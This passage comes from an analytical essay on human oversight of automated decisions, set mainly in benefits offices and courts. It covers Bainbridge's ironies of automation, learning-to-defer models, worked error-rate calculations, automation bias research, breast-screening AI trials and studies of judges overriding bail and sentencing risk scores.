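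People also struggle to monitor automated systems. Laboratory studies have found that even highly motivated people can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

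The irony of automation that matters most for office decisions is that an organisation installs a computer because it decides better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its decisions. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. The computer is faster and takes more factors into account, so the operator can't follow its reasoning in real time and can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. If human judgement was too poor to make the decision, it is hard to see why it should prevail when the operator and the computer disagree.

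Bainbridge's points about fading skill and about checking a supposedly better decision-maker also apply to a benefits office. Her point about time pressure doesn't necessarily apply, because a claim doesn't get out of control while the officer reads the file. Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure, but an agency that gives its officers four minutes per file recreates that pressure.

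Her remedies cost money or efficiency:

- Operators should control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator.
- Automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that quietly compensates for a fault can hide it until nobody can recover.
- If people have to check decisions in detail, the computer should decide by methods and at a speed they can follow, even if better methods exist.
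- If a failure would leave only seconds to respond, the response must be automatic. If nobody can build a reliable one and the cost of failure is unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

She advised against staging failures to keep operators alert, since the operators would stop trusting the system. She also thought that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, might need the most spending on training.

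The 1951 report anticipated some of this. In passages that De Winter and Dodou quote, it warned against assuming that people can monitor complex machines and "take over" after a breakdown, and it advised giving operators active roles, but later readers remembered only its list.

### The objection to dividing tasks at all

In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) reject allocation by list because it assumes that a designer can substitute a machine for a person in one task and leave the other tasks unchanged. They argue that automation transforms how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They would have designers ask how to make people and machines "get along together" rather than which of them should do each task.

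Suppose an agency automates the reading of payslips, which its officers find tedious. When officers read the payslips themselves, they also noticed if a claimant's hours had collapsed or an employer kept paying late, and they asked about it at the interview. Now they get only an income figure, so automating the payslips has also changed the interview, even though officers still conduct it.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) adds that specialists tend to treat variation in human performance as a liability, although few of their own solutions would work without it. An officer who improvises because the form has no box for a claimant's situation is usefully inconsistent. Jones (2015), in *The Ironies of Automation Law*, extends the criticism to legislators and courts. From five case studies, on subjects ranging from railway safety to automated phone calls, she concludes that simply adding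 or removing a person tends to weaken protection of the value at stake.

De Winter and Dodou reply that theories of cooperation are hard to test and don't settle whether to automate a given function. They have a point, because an agency with thousands of claims must still decide whether a person or a machine handles each one. But such an agency could easily make the mistake, identified by Dekker and Woods, of measuring its officers' accuracy before automation and assuming it will stay the same afterwards.

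### When to pass a case to a person

The division can vary from case to case. Bainbridge describes a 1979 experiment by Chu and Rouse in which the computer took over decisions whenever the operator fell behind. If the operator was steering by hand, the computer stepped in when one other task was waiting, or three if an autopilot was on. In deferral, the system instead decides by default and passes some cases to a person.

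The basic rule is to compare expected losses. Let *L* be the loss from an error, whoever makes it, and *c* the loss from doing a review. For a given kind of case, the machine errs with probability *m* and the person with probability *h*.

expected loss if the machine decides = *m* × *L*

expected loss if the person decides = *h* × *L* + *c*

The machine should pass a case to a person when *m* × *L* > *h* × *L* + *c*, where *m* and *h* are the machine's and the person's chances of error, *L* is the loss from an error, and *c* is the cost of the person's review. Dividing by *L* gives *m* − *h* > *c*/*L*, so the person must be more accurate than the machine by enough to justify the cost of review.

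Suppose an error costs 1,000 and a review costs 40, so a review is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of error by more than 4 percentage points. Suppose also that the person errs on 8% of cases, while the machine errs on 2% of clear cases and 20% of hard ones.

| | Machine decides | Person decides | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear case | 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 | 0.08 × 1,000 + 40 = 120 | Machine |
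| Hard case | 0.20 × 1,000 = 200 | 0.08 × 1,000 + 40 = 120 | Person |

If 70% of cases are clear, the machine alone would cost an average of 74 per case and the person alone 120. Dividing the cases between them lowers the average cost to 50 and errors to 3.8 per 100 cases, compared with 7.4 for the machine alone and 8 for the person alone.

The result depends heavily on whether the person's 8% error rate holds for hard cases or is an average across all cases. If it is an average, the person might err on 4% of clear cases and 17% of hard ones, which also comes to about 8% overall. A hard case would then cost 170 + 40 = 210 with the person and 200 with the machine, so the machine should decide every case. An agency that knows only its officers' overall error rate can't tell which situation it is in.

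The machine must also identify which cases are hard. If it estimates a 5% chance of error on a case where the true chance is 20%, it will compare 50 with 120 and keep a case that it should have passed to a person. If an agency has only enough officers to review 10% of cases, it should send them the cases where review saves the most, which has the same effect as raising *c* until the officers can handle the queue.

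### Learning to defer

An older way of applying the rule, which the engineer C. K. Chow analysed in 1970, sets aside any case where the machine's confidence falls below a cut-off, whether or not the person would do better. In 2018 David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed "learning to defer", in which the system also trains on a record of the person's past decisions and so learns where that person is strong or weak.

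Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag showed in 2020 how to train one model both to answer and to decide when to defer to a person. The model has an output for each possible answer and one more for "defer". Training raises the output for the correct answer and, whenever the person got the case right, also raises the output for "defer". With enough data, the answer outputs become proportional to the chance that each answer is correct, and the "defer" output to the chance that the person is correct.

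If a claim is 70% likely to qualify and the officer is right about that kind of claim 90% of the time, the outputs for grant, deny and defer are in the ratio 70 : 30 : 90. Scaled to add up to 1, they are about 0.37, 0.16 and 0.47. "Defer" is the largest, so the claim goes to the officer. This version does not include a penalty for sending a claim to the officer.

In 2022, Rajeev Verma and Eric Nalisnick found that such a model's estimates of the person's accuracy could be badly off, even exceeding 100%, and they offered a version that avoids this. In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues proved that finding a good pairing of predictor and deferral rule is computationally intractable in the worst case, even for simple linear models.

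More recent methods choose among several people. In 2024 Jean Alves and colleagues added limits on how many cases each person can take, and cut the cost of errors in fraud detection by about 8% on average compared with other methods, though the analysts in their tests were simulated. In 2025 Yannis Montreuil and colleagues proposed methods that send one case to several experts at once.

In 2023, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues tested a way of dividing mammogram readings between clinicians and an existing AI system. They used past cases, including real clinicians' decisions, to learn which of the system's scores meant a clinician should decide. On records from British breast screening, this cut false alarms by 25% compared with the usual double reading, without missing more cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. But the clinicians had made those readings in ordinary practice,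 with easy and hard images mixed together. The study couldn't show whether they would read as well after months of seeing only the images the machine passed on, and Bainbridge's argument is a reason to doubt it.

### When authority affects effort

The deferral rule also assumes that the officer will try equally hard under any arrangement. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, drop that assumption in a model where an organisation gives decision authority either to a person or to an AI. The AI's choices are closer to what the organisation wants, but the person can learn more about the options by making an effort. A person whose findings won't affect the outcome has little reason to make that effort. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) compares this danger to falling asleep at the wheel.

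A much simpler example, with invented numbers, shows how this can make a more accurate machine a worse choice. An officer has the final say on claims. She is always right about those she investigates, and on the rest she follows the software, which is right with probability *a*. Investigating a claim therefore corrects an error with probability 1 − *a*. Suppose she values each correction at 1, and the effort of investigating a share *e* of her claims at −*e*²/8 per claim on file. She does best with the *e* that maximises *e*(1 − *a*) − *e*²/8, which is *e* = 4(1 − *a*). The share of correct decisions is then *a* + *e*(1 − *a*).

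| Software's accuracy | Claims she investigates | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 96% |
| 90% | 40% | 94% |
| 95% | 20% | 96% |

When the software's accuracy improves from 80% to 90%, it makes 10 fewer errors in every 100 claims, but the officer catches 12 fewer errors. If the software made the final decisions, she would investigate nothing and the overall accuracy would be the same as the software's.

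Her authority to decide is less useful to the agency if her aims differ from its own. Suppose the agency would consider 8% of the decisions she makes after investigating to be wrong. Her investigations then improve decisions only if the software is right less than 92% of the time. If the software is 95% accurate, the agency should let it decide.

Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation that wants a person to put in effort is more likely to give them authority, invest less in making the AI reliable, and adopt an AI that may be biased. Bias can help because someone who dislikes what the software would do has more reason to investigate. A public agency that followed this advice would find it hard to defend to a claimant whose file the officer never opened. Auditing a sample of files can encourage effort without making the software worse.

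### What the models assume away

All these calculations use error rates, which are measured by comparing decisions with correct answers. A benefits agency may eventually discover that it paid someone who didn't qualify, but it seldom discovers that it refused someone who did unless that person appeals. Estimates of *m* and *h* based on the agency's records will therefore miss many wrongful refusals, whether an officer or the software made them.

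Somebody also has to set the cost of an error. A family may lose its home because of a wrongful refusal that appears in the agency's accounts as a saving. If, in the worked example, the agency counts only 300 of the 1,000 that an error costs, a hard case costs 60 with the machine and 24 + 40 = 64 with the officer, so the rule sends nobody to an officer. The formulas also leave out a claimant's interest in being heard by a person, apart from any effect on accuracy.

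The models also assume that the person judges the case independently, but in practice the file often includes the machine's answer. Elizabeth Bondi and colleagues found in 2022 that people's accuracy in labelling wildlife photographs depended on whether they knew that a model had deferred the picture and whether they saw its guess. If an officer simply confirms the machine's denial, her error rate on hard cases becomes the machine's 20%. Each hard case then costs 240 instead of the 120 that justified passing it to her, and the agency would have lost less by letting the machine decide.

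## Does adding a person make decisions more accurate?

Many organisations have no deferral rule and instead have a person check every decision the software makes. Checking improves accuracy only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce.

### Errors caught and errors added

Suppose benefits software decides 1,000 claims and gets 50 wrong. An officer who reviews them all catches 40% of the errors, or 20, and leaves 30. She also wrongly overturns 3% of the 950 correct decisions, which adds about 28 new errors. The agency ends up with about 58 errors instead of 50, and it has paid for 1,000 reviews. The total rises because the software makes 19 correct decisions for every wrong one, so overturning even 3% of the correct ones adds more errors than the officer catches.

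Let *q* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that she wrongly changes.

share wrong after review = *q*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *q*)*f*

Review lowers the error rate only when *d*/*f* > (1 − *q*)/*q*, where *q* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *d* is the officer's chance of changing a wrong output, and *f* is her chance of changing a right one. If 5% of outputs are wrong, she must be more than 19 times as likely to change a wrong output as a right one, but she is only about 13 times as likely. She therefore helps only if the software errs on more than *f*/(*d* + *f*) of claims, which for her is about 7%.

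| Software's errors per 1,000 claims | Errors after her review |
|---|---|
| 200 | 144 |
| 100 | 87 |
| 50 | 58 |
| 20 | 41 |

An officer who was a useful check on the first version of a system can do more harm than good after engineers improve it, even if the officer works just as carefully.

Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. If the 20 errors she catches are wrongful refusals, the 28 she adds are wrongful payments, and a wrongful refusal does twice as much harm, her review reduces total harm even though it increases the number of errors. The formula also assumes a yes-or-no decision, where reversing a wrong answer always corrects it. An officer who notices that a benefit amount is wrong may replace it with another wrong amount.

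Telling the officer to be more sceptical wouldn't necessarily help. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat review as a problem of signal detection, which separates how well someone can tell wrong outputs from right ones from how ready she is to object. In the standard version of the model, if the officer's ability to tell them apart stays the same but she objects more freely and catches 60% of the errors, her wrongful overturns rise from 3% to about 8.5%, and the total reaches 100 errors. If she objects only when she is surer, and catches just 20%, her wrongful overturns fall to about 0.7% and the total is 46, the only result that improves on the software.

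*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people fail to reject false face-recognition matches and how often they fail to accept genuine ones. Its 801 untrained volunteers judged pairs of photographs without knowing what the software had concluded. Some pairs showed different people whom one of four commercial algorithms would have matched, and others showed the same person twice. The volunteers failed to reject 8.5% of the false matches that appear only at looser security settings and 21% of those that survive a much stricter setting. (The paper's discussion describes detection as dropping by more than half, but by its own figures detection fell from about 91% to 79%, while misses more than doubled.) The volunteers also failed to accept a third of the genuine matches.

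With those rates at the strict setting, review would reduce errors only if more than about 29% of the reported matches were false. That threshold is too pessimistic for ordinary use, because the researchers chose especially difficult pairs of both kinds and counted "not sure" as a rejection. The fall in detection matters more, because a stricter setting leaves fewer false matches and the ones that remain look more alike, so *q* and *d* drop together. At the strict setting, volunteers also accepted nearly twice as many false matches from one algorithm as from another, although the two algorithms were about equally accurate.

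### Teams compared with people and software alone

Most experiments compare people alone, AI alone, and people using AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people using AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large gain. But they did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

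If the law requires an officer to decide, the agency should measure how much more accurate officers are with the software than without it. An agency that wants to know whether officers improve on the software's accuracy needs to compare the two together against the software alone. Comparing the combination against whichever is more accurate alone, the officer or the software, is a demanding test. The agency may not know in advance which that will be, and picking the higher of two noisy scores afterwards slightly overstates the accuracy of the benchmark.

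Losses occurred mainly in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, such as granting or denying a claim. Tasks such as writing or making images showed a gain over the better of the person or the AI alone, but there were too few results to rule out chance. Relative skill mattered more than the type of task. The combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations where people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better.

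Vaccaro and her co-authors illustrate this with an earlier set of experiments that used the same interface and equally accurate software for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI made 27 errors per 100 hotel reviews, and people using it made 31. On the bird task, people using the AI reduced errors from 27 per 100 to 10. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves over the software. If so, a reviewer would help least on tasks that people do poorly, which are the ones where an agency has the strongest reason to buy the software.

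The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents found the studies and extracted the numbers, drawing on 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier set. People with AI again outperformed people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and again did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. The second estimate uses only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experimenters tested the AI by itself. The researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. They also included only peer-reviewed experiments, which lag well behind the newest models.

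Results were better in studies where people and AI handled separate parts of a task than in studies where both worked on the whole task. The earlier analysis had found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance. Even in the larger set, this is a correlation, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways.

### Why accurate advice may not help

People could do worse than the software by ignoring it, but *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found something more unexpected. In the study, 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. They saw the image alone, the image with an AI's probabilities of disease, the image with the patient's clinical history, or all three. The researchers judged accuracy against the averaged opinion of five specialists, because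 most of the conditions being assessed have no definitive test.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its estimates, they moved their own about 18% closer to the AI's, but on average they became no more accurate. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI was not given, reduced their average error by 4%.

AI advice did not change radiologists' accuracy on average because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. The advice helped when the radiologist was unsure, or when the AI predicted with high confidence that a disease was absent. It hurt when the AI's prediction was uncertain, or when the radiologist had been confident that nothing was wrong.

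Agarwal and his co-authors trace this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading even though both came partly from the same image. If a radiologist starts with even odds and then sees a shadow, she might put the odds of disease at 3 to 1. The AI detects the same shadow and also gives 3 to 1. A radiologist who counts these as separate evidence multiplies them to get 9 to 1, a 90% chance of disease, when the shadow supports only 75%. Giving the AI too little weight would not by itself stop its advice from improving diagnosis, but double counting can make a radiologist less accurate than she would have been without the AI.

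In the study's calculations, the best arrangement gave most patients either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's output. The AI dates from 2019, so the split between radiologists and AI would probably change with a newer model. Double counting could persist, because it comes from how people combine evidence.

In *Putting a Human in the Loop*, on Oxford Law Blogs, Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova describe an experiment on letting people adjust automated estimates. They asked 292 students at ETH Zurich to predict other people's maths test results using short profiles and an estimate from their choice of a statistical model or other people. The two sources gave almost identical estimates. Participants chose the model 66% of the time when they had to accept the estimate unchanged. When they could adjust it, that share rose by 7 percentage points,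 and they felt more confident in their predictions. But their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They adjusted estimates with large errors less often than those with small errors, and by smaller amounts.

An agency could use this finding to justify giving officers an override, since people accept a tool more readily when they can change its output, but it gives little reason to expect the override to catch the worst mistakes. However, the students had no special knowledge of the people in the profiles, while an officer who has interviewed a claimant may have information that the software lacks.

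In a 2019 experiment, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online participants to predict whether criminal defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release. Participants who saw a risk score still made less accurate predictions than the score alone, and they couldn't tell how accurate either they or the score had been. Seeing the score also raised their estimates of risk for Black defendants and lowered them for white ones.

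Their 2021 experiment, with 2,140 lay participants, examined predictions separately from decisions. Seeing a risk score made people react more strongly to perceived risk when deciding whom to detain, which widened the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In a second task, on government loans, seeing a score made people more cautious and reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%. Both shifts worked against the benefit of more accurate predictions. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, cites the experiment as evidence that scores can change how people weigh evidence and responsibility. An official has to weigh risk against a defendant's liberty or an applicant's need, and a score that measures only the risk can lead the official to give it more weight.

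### Automation bias and undue distrust

Automation bias takes two forms. People follow wrong advice from an automated aid, or they miss a problem that the aid didn't flag. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls these errors of commission and errors of omission. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick observed both in a simulated flight task in 1999. Participants who had only the instruments did better at monitoring than those who also had a highly but not perfectly reliable aid. The aided participants missed events that the aid failed to announce, and followed its wrong instructions even when instruments they knew to be fully reliable contradicted it.

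Professional pilots made both kinds of error in a 1998 simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues. Telling pilots they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference, although those who already felt accountable checked the automation more often. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who attributed such errors to how people allocate attention. By their explanation, someone busy with other work will reasonably check a device less often if it is nearly always right.

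Medical experiments have since found the same two errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes one in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. Each gap overstates the harm from wrong suggestions because it also includes the benefit of correct ones.

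An eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers measures omissions more cleanly, because the same people read the images with and without AI prompts. On cancers the AI had missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. The sample was very small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors in the test.

In another experiment that Sánchez covers, wrong advice lowered doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or from a human expert, so the effect may not be specific to machines.

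People can also trust automated systems too little. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that participants who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it outperform a person. They forgave a person's mistakes more readily than the algorithm's. The same researchers reported in 2018 that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly, which fits the ETH students' preference. Frequent false alarms also commonly lead people to distrust a device and stop responding to it.

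In the formula, automation bias lowers *d*, the share of errors that the reviewer catches, and undue distrust raises *f*, the share of correct outputs that she makes wrong. Training that makes officers warier of the software may correct automation bias but cause undue distrust. A reviewer can also have both problems at once, as the ETH students did when they adjusted good estimates and left bad ones unchanged.

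### Results with language models

Classic decision aids gave a warning or a number, while language models give fluent explanations for their advice. These explanations might make the advice easier to check or just more persuasive.

In a 2024 trial, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult written cases, with or without access to GPT-4, a language model released in 2023. According to Sánchez, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't establish why the doctors gained so little from the model. They may have asked it the wrong questions, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

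Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested more structured arrangements in which the AI gave either a first or a second opinion. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that both improved doctors' diagnoses compared with conventional resources, but neither clearly beat the AI alone. So doctors can benefit from AI, even though those in Goh's trial did not. The results still fit the larger pattern, in which people with AI do better than people alone but not better than the AI alone.

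Automation bias has also persisted with newer technology. In one randomised trial, 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training still reasoned less accurately when a language model's advice contained deliberate errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the effect without removing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra effort. An officer who needs a countersignature to depart from the software faces a similar obstacle.

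The best recent result for assisted review comes from *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), a study done with the Los Angeles Superior Court on debt cases in which the defendant has usually not responded. Court attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements. Among 188 cases where the court had granted judgment, the researchers found defects that should have prevented the judgment in 4% and reduced the award in 10%.

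Researchers built an assistant that checks each requirement and cites the passage or table it relied on. In a controlled study with 66 law students, reviewers using it were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster than those without it. The largest gains were on requirements that involve long document searches. Checking a highlighted passage is much quicker than finding it, whereas checking a diagnosis may take as much thought as making one. The students had more time and resources than the court's staff, so the study shows that such a tool can work, but not how well it would work when staff have four minutes per case.

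### Breast screening

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a new division of work between radiologists and AI on real patients. Ordinarily, two radiologists read every screening mammogram in Sweden. In the trial, an AI gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read those with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to examine.

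The trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to AI-supported mammography screening or ordinary double reading. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and had 44% less reading to do. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues in January 2026, gives the final results, which cover cancers that appeared after a clear screening result.

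| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that screening detected (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women whom screening cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers appearing between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Screening therefore caught a larger share of cancers without raising more false alarms, the combination needed for review to make decisions more accurate. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings (82 versus 93), but a difference that small could easily be chance. The trial mainly tested whether the new arrangement was more than 20% worse, and the results ruled that out. They don't show whether it saves lives, or how many of the extra cancers it detected would never have caused harm.

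MASAI is stronger evidence for one way of using people than for human review in general. The AI directed radiologists' attention, and its markings gave them something specific to check, rather than a finished diagnosis to approve. At least one radiologist read every image, so the trial doesn't show how the AI would have done alone.

Other designs keep the judgements separate for longer. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study that added AI as an independent third reader whose results the two radiologists didn't see. A high enough AI score sent the images to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged them. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that, across more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases, pooling the answers of people and AI systems was more accurate than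 using either group alone because they made different mistakes.

Combining judgments can make decisions much more accurate. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If they all err on the same cases, the vote is still right only 80% of the time. A reviewer who sees the machine's answer first tends to share its errors, which reduces the accuracy gained from a second opinion.

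### From the laboratory to the office

An officer who sees one bad output a week may catch a smaller share of errors than people do in experiments, because people are worse at finding rare things. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Experiments include many wrong outputs because researchers need them to study. In the experiment with 27 radiologists, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than an agency would tolerate.

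In some ways, an official is better placed than a study participant. An experienced caseworker can telephone the claimant and can learn which claims the software tends to get wrong, while a participant may see only a dozen examples. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks and are disconnected from what overseers do.

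Working conditions can also change the results. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in real clinics, where researchers could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. The researchers took this as strong evidence that doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot's assessments. It is weaker evidence that the chatbot had no influence, since two doctors can write similar notes after very different amounts of thought.

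Career incentives and workload could raise or lower an official's error rates. Unlike an experiment participant paid for accuracy, a benefits officer penalized only for overpayments has reason to question "grant" recommendations but not "deny" ones. If she has 60 files due by the evening, she may stop questioning either kind.

Experiments that measure accuracy need a correct answer to compare decisions against, such as a panel's diagnosis or a test score. Legal decisions may not have one. For example, an officer may have to decide under a statute whether refusing a claim would cause exceptional hardship, and two conscientious officers can disagree about that without either being mistaken. Researchers cannot count the errors a reviewer catches or adds in such cases until someone defines what counts as an error.

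## Do officials follow or overrule the recommendations they are given?

Court and agency records show what officials do when a recommendation arrives along with a caseload and a supervisor. All the systems in this table were advisory on paper:

| Setting | Recommendation | Share overruled |
|---|---|---|
| Polish job centres | Give the jobseeker the calculated profile | 0.58% |
| Bail court in a mid-Atlantic US city | Release the defendant | 12% |
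| The same bail court | Detain the defendant | 54% |
| Virginia criminal courts | Keep a low-risk offender out of jail or prison | More than half |
| Kentucky bail courts | Don't require money bail | About two-thirds, for the median judge |

The Kentucky figure comes from Stevenson and Doleac (2018). The more informative studies compare similar cases that received different recommendations, or no recommendation, because an override rate doesn't show how many decisions the recommendations changed.

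### Bail and sentencing

American judges who set bail decide whether an arrested person can go home before trial and whether they must put up money first. In June 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a score that predicts whether a defendant will miss court or be rearrested. Release without money bail became the default for defendants with low or moderate scores, but judges could still require money.

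The legal scholar Megan Stevenson studied the change in 2018, using more than a million cases. According to The Intercept (2020), she found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points within months, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by the start of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," she said. Total releases rose only slightly, presumably because many of the defendants would have posted bail anyway. Missed court dates and pretrial arrests also increased. The main weakness of this before-and-after comparison is that other things, such as arrest practices, also changed, so the defendants in the two periods may have differed.

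Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separates the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the risk score. Kentucky's judges could already see risk levels before June 2011, when a recommendation against money bail was added for low- and moderate-risk cases. The method of calculating the levels stayed the same. Albright compared these cases with high-risk cases, which received no such recommendation, and found that decisions not to set money bail rose by 50%. Some of that rise could have come from judges who had previously ignored the scores and now had to consider them. She estimates that judges had already been using the scores in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the rest, she attributes to the recommendation itself a 30–40% rise in decisions not to set money bail for cases near the cut-off.

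Her estimate is valid only if nothing else affected the risk groups differently in June 2011, but a further check supports it. People facing minor charges with no risk factors are obviously low-risk, so a judge learns nothing new from their scores. Yet decisions not to set money bail rose by about 15 percentage points in that group, so the recommendation must have changed something besides the judges' predictions. Albright argues that it reduced their liability, since a judge who releases someone on official advice shares the blame if things go wrong.

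Virginia's courts began using risk scores for non-violent felony offenders in the early 2000s, as part of the state's sentencing guidelines. The guidelines recommended an alternative to jail or prison for offenders who scored below a cut-off. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders just below the cut-off with otherwise very similar offenders just above it. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. On the influence measure from the two benefits offices, this 6-point gap makes the Virginia score clearly advisory, at least near the cut-off.

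Using the scores shifted prison time from low-scoring to high-scoring defendants, but overall incarceration of non-violent offenders stayed the same and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. This was partly because judges were often lenient towards young defendants. Youth raises the score because it is one of the best predictors of reoffending, but courts have long treated it as a reason for a lighter sentence. Use of the score increased young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points.

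These judges cared about blameworthiness as well as risk, and the score measured only risk, so they were not necessarily predicting badly. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) report that strictly following the score would have reduced incarceration overall but increased sentences for the young. The score's accuracy can't settle whether that would have been an improvement. The estimates of overall effects assume that, without the score, defendants eligible for scoring would have followed the same trend as those who weren't. Because even a good model explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending, a modest benefit would have been hard to detect.

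Judges did not always treat defendants with the same score equally. In a 2019 working paper on Kentucky, Albright found that judges departed from the lenient default more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for white defendants with similar scores. Judges in whiter counties also adopted the default more readily. In Virginia, racial disparities did not detectably change statewide, but they grew in the courts that seemed to rely on the scores most. Judges there were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. Some of these differences could reflect case details that judges saw but researchers' datasets lacked. Still, they are a reason to examine departures by group, since an average override rate would hide them.

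### Whether overruling improves the outcome

A judge who departs from a recommendation may have information the tool lacks, or may be wrong. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tried to determine which was the case, using 37,855 cases that 62 judges handled in a mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020.

Comparing raw rates of misconduct would be unfair to lenient judges, who release riskier people, so the researchers compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants, and 16% of those miss court or are rearrested. If only 14% would have done so had the city released the 80% with the lowest scores, the judge's selection led to more misconduct than the tool's would have.

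Judges detained some of those low-scoring people, so nobody knows what they would have done if released. Judges in this city work in shifts and receive cases almost at random, so each sees a similar mix of defendants. Some released nearly everyone with a low score. The researchers used the pattern across judges to estimate what would have happened if all the low-scoring defendants had gone free.

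At the same release rates, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than under the tool. About 90% of judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than they would have by choosing at random.

The successful judges overrode the tool about as often as the less successful ones, and the defendants in those cases looked similar on the factors the tool used. The two groups of judges had similar experience and political affiliations, but far fewer of the successful judges had worked in law enforcement. In a survey, the successful judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the less successful judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested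 for a serious violent offence while on release.

Letting only the best 10% of judges override the tool would be difficult, because the estimates for individual judges were mostly too imprecise to identify them. The overall result also relies heavily on the extrapolation. Without assumptions about how the detained defendants would have behaved, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. Judges might also have had other aims, as in Virginia, although the law in this city lets them consider only the risk of misconduct, and the result held for several definitions of misconduct.

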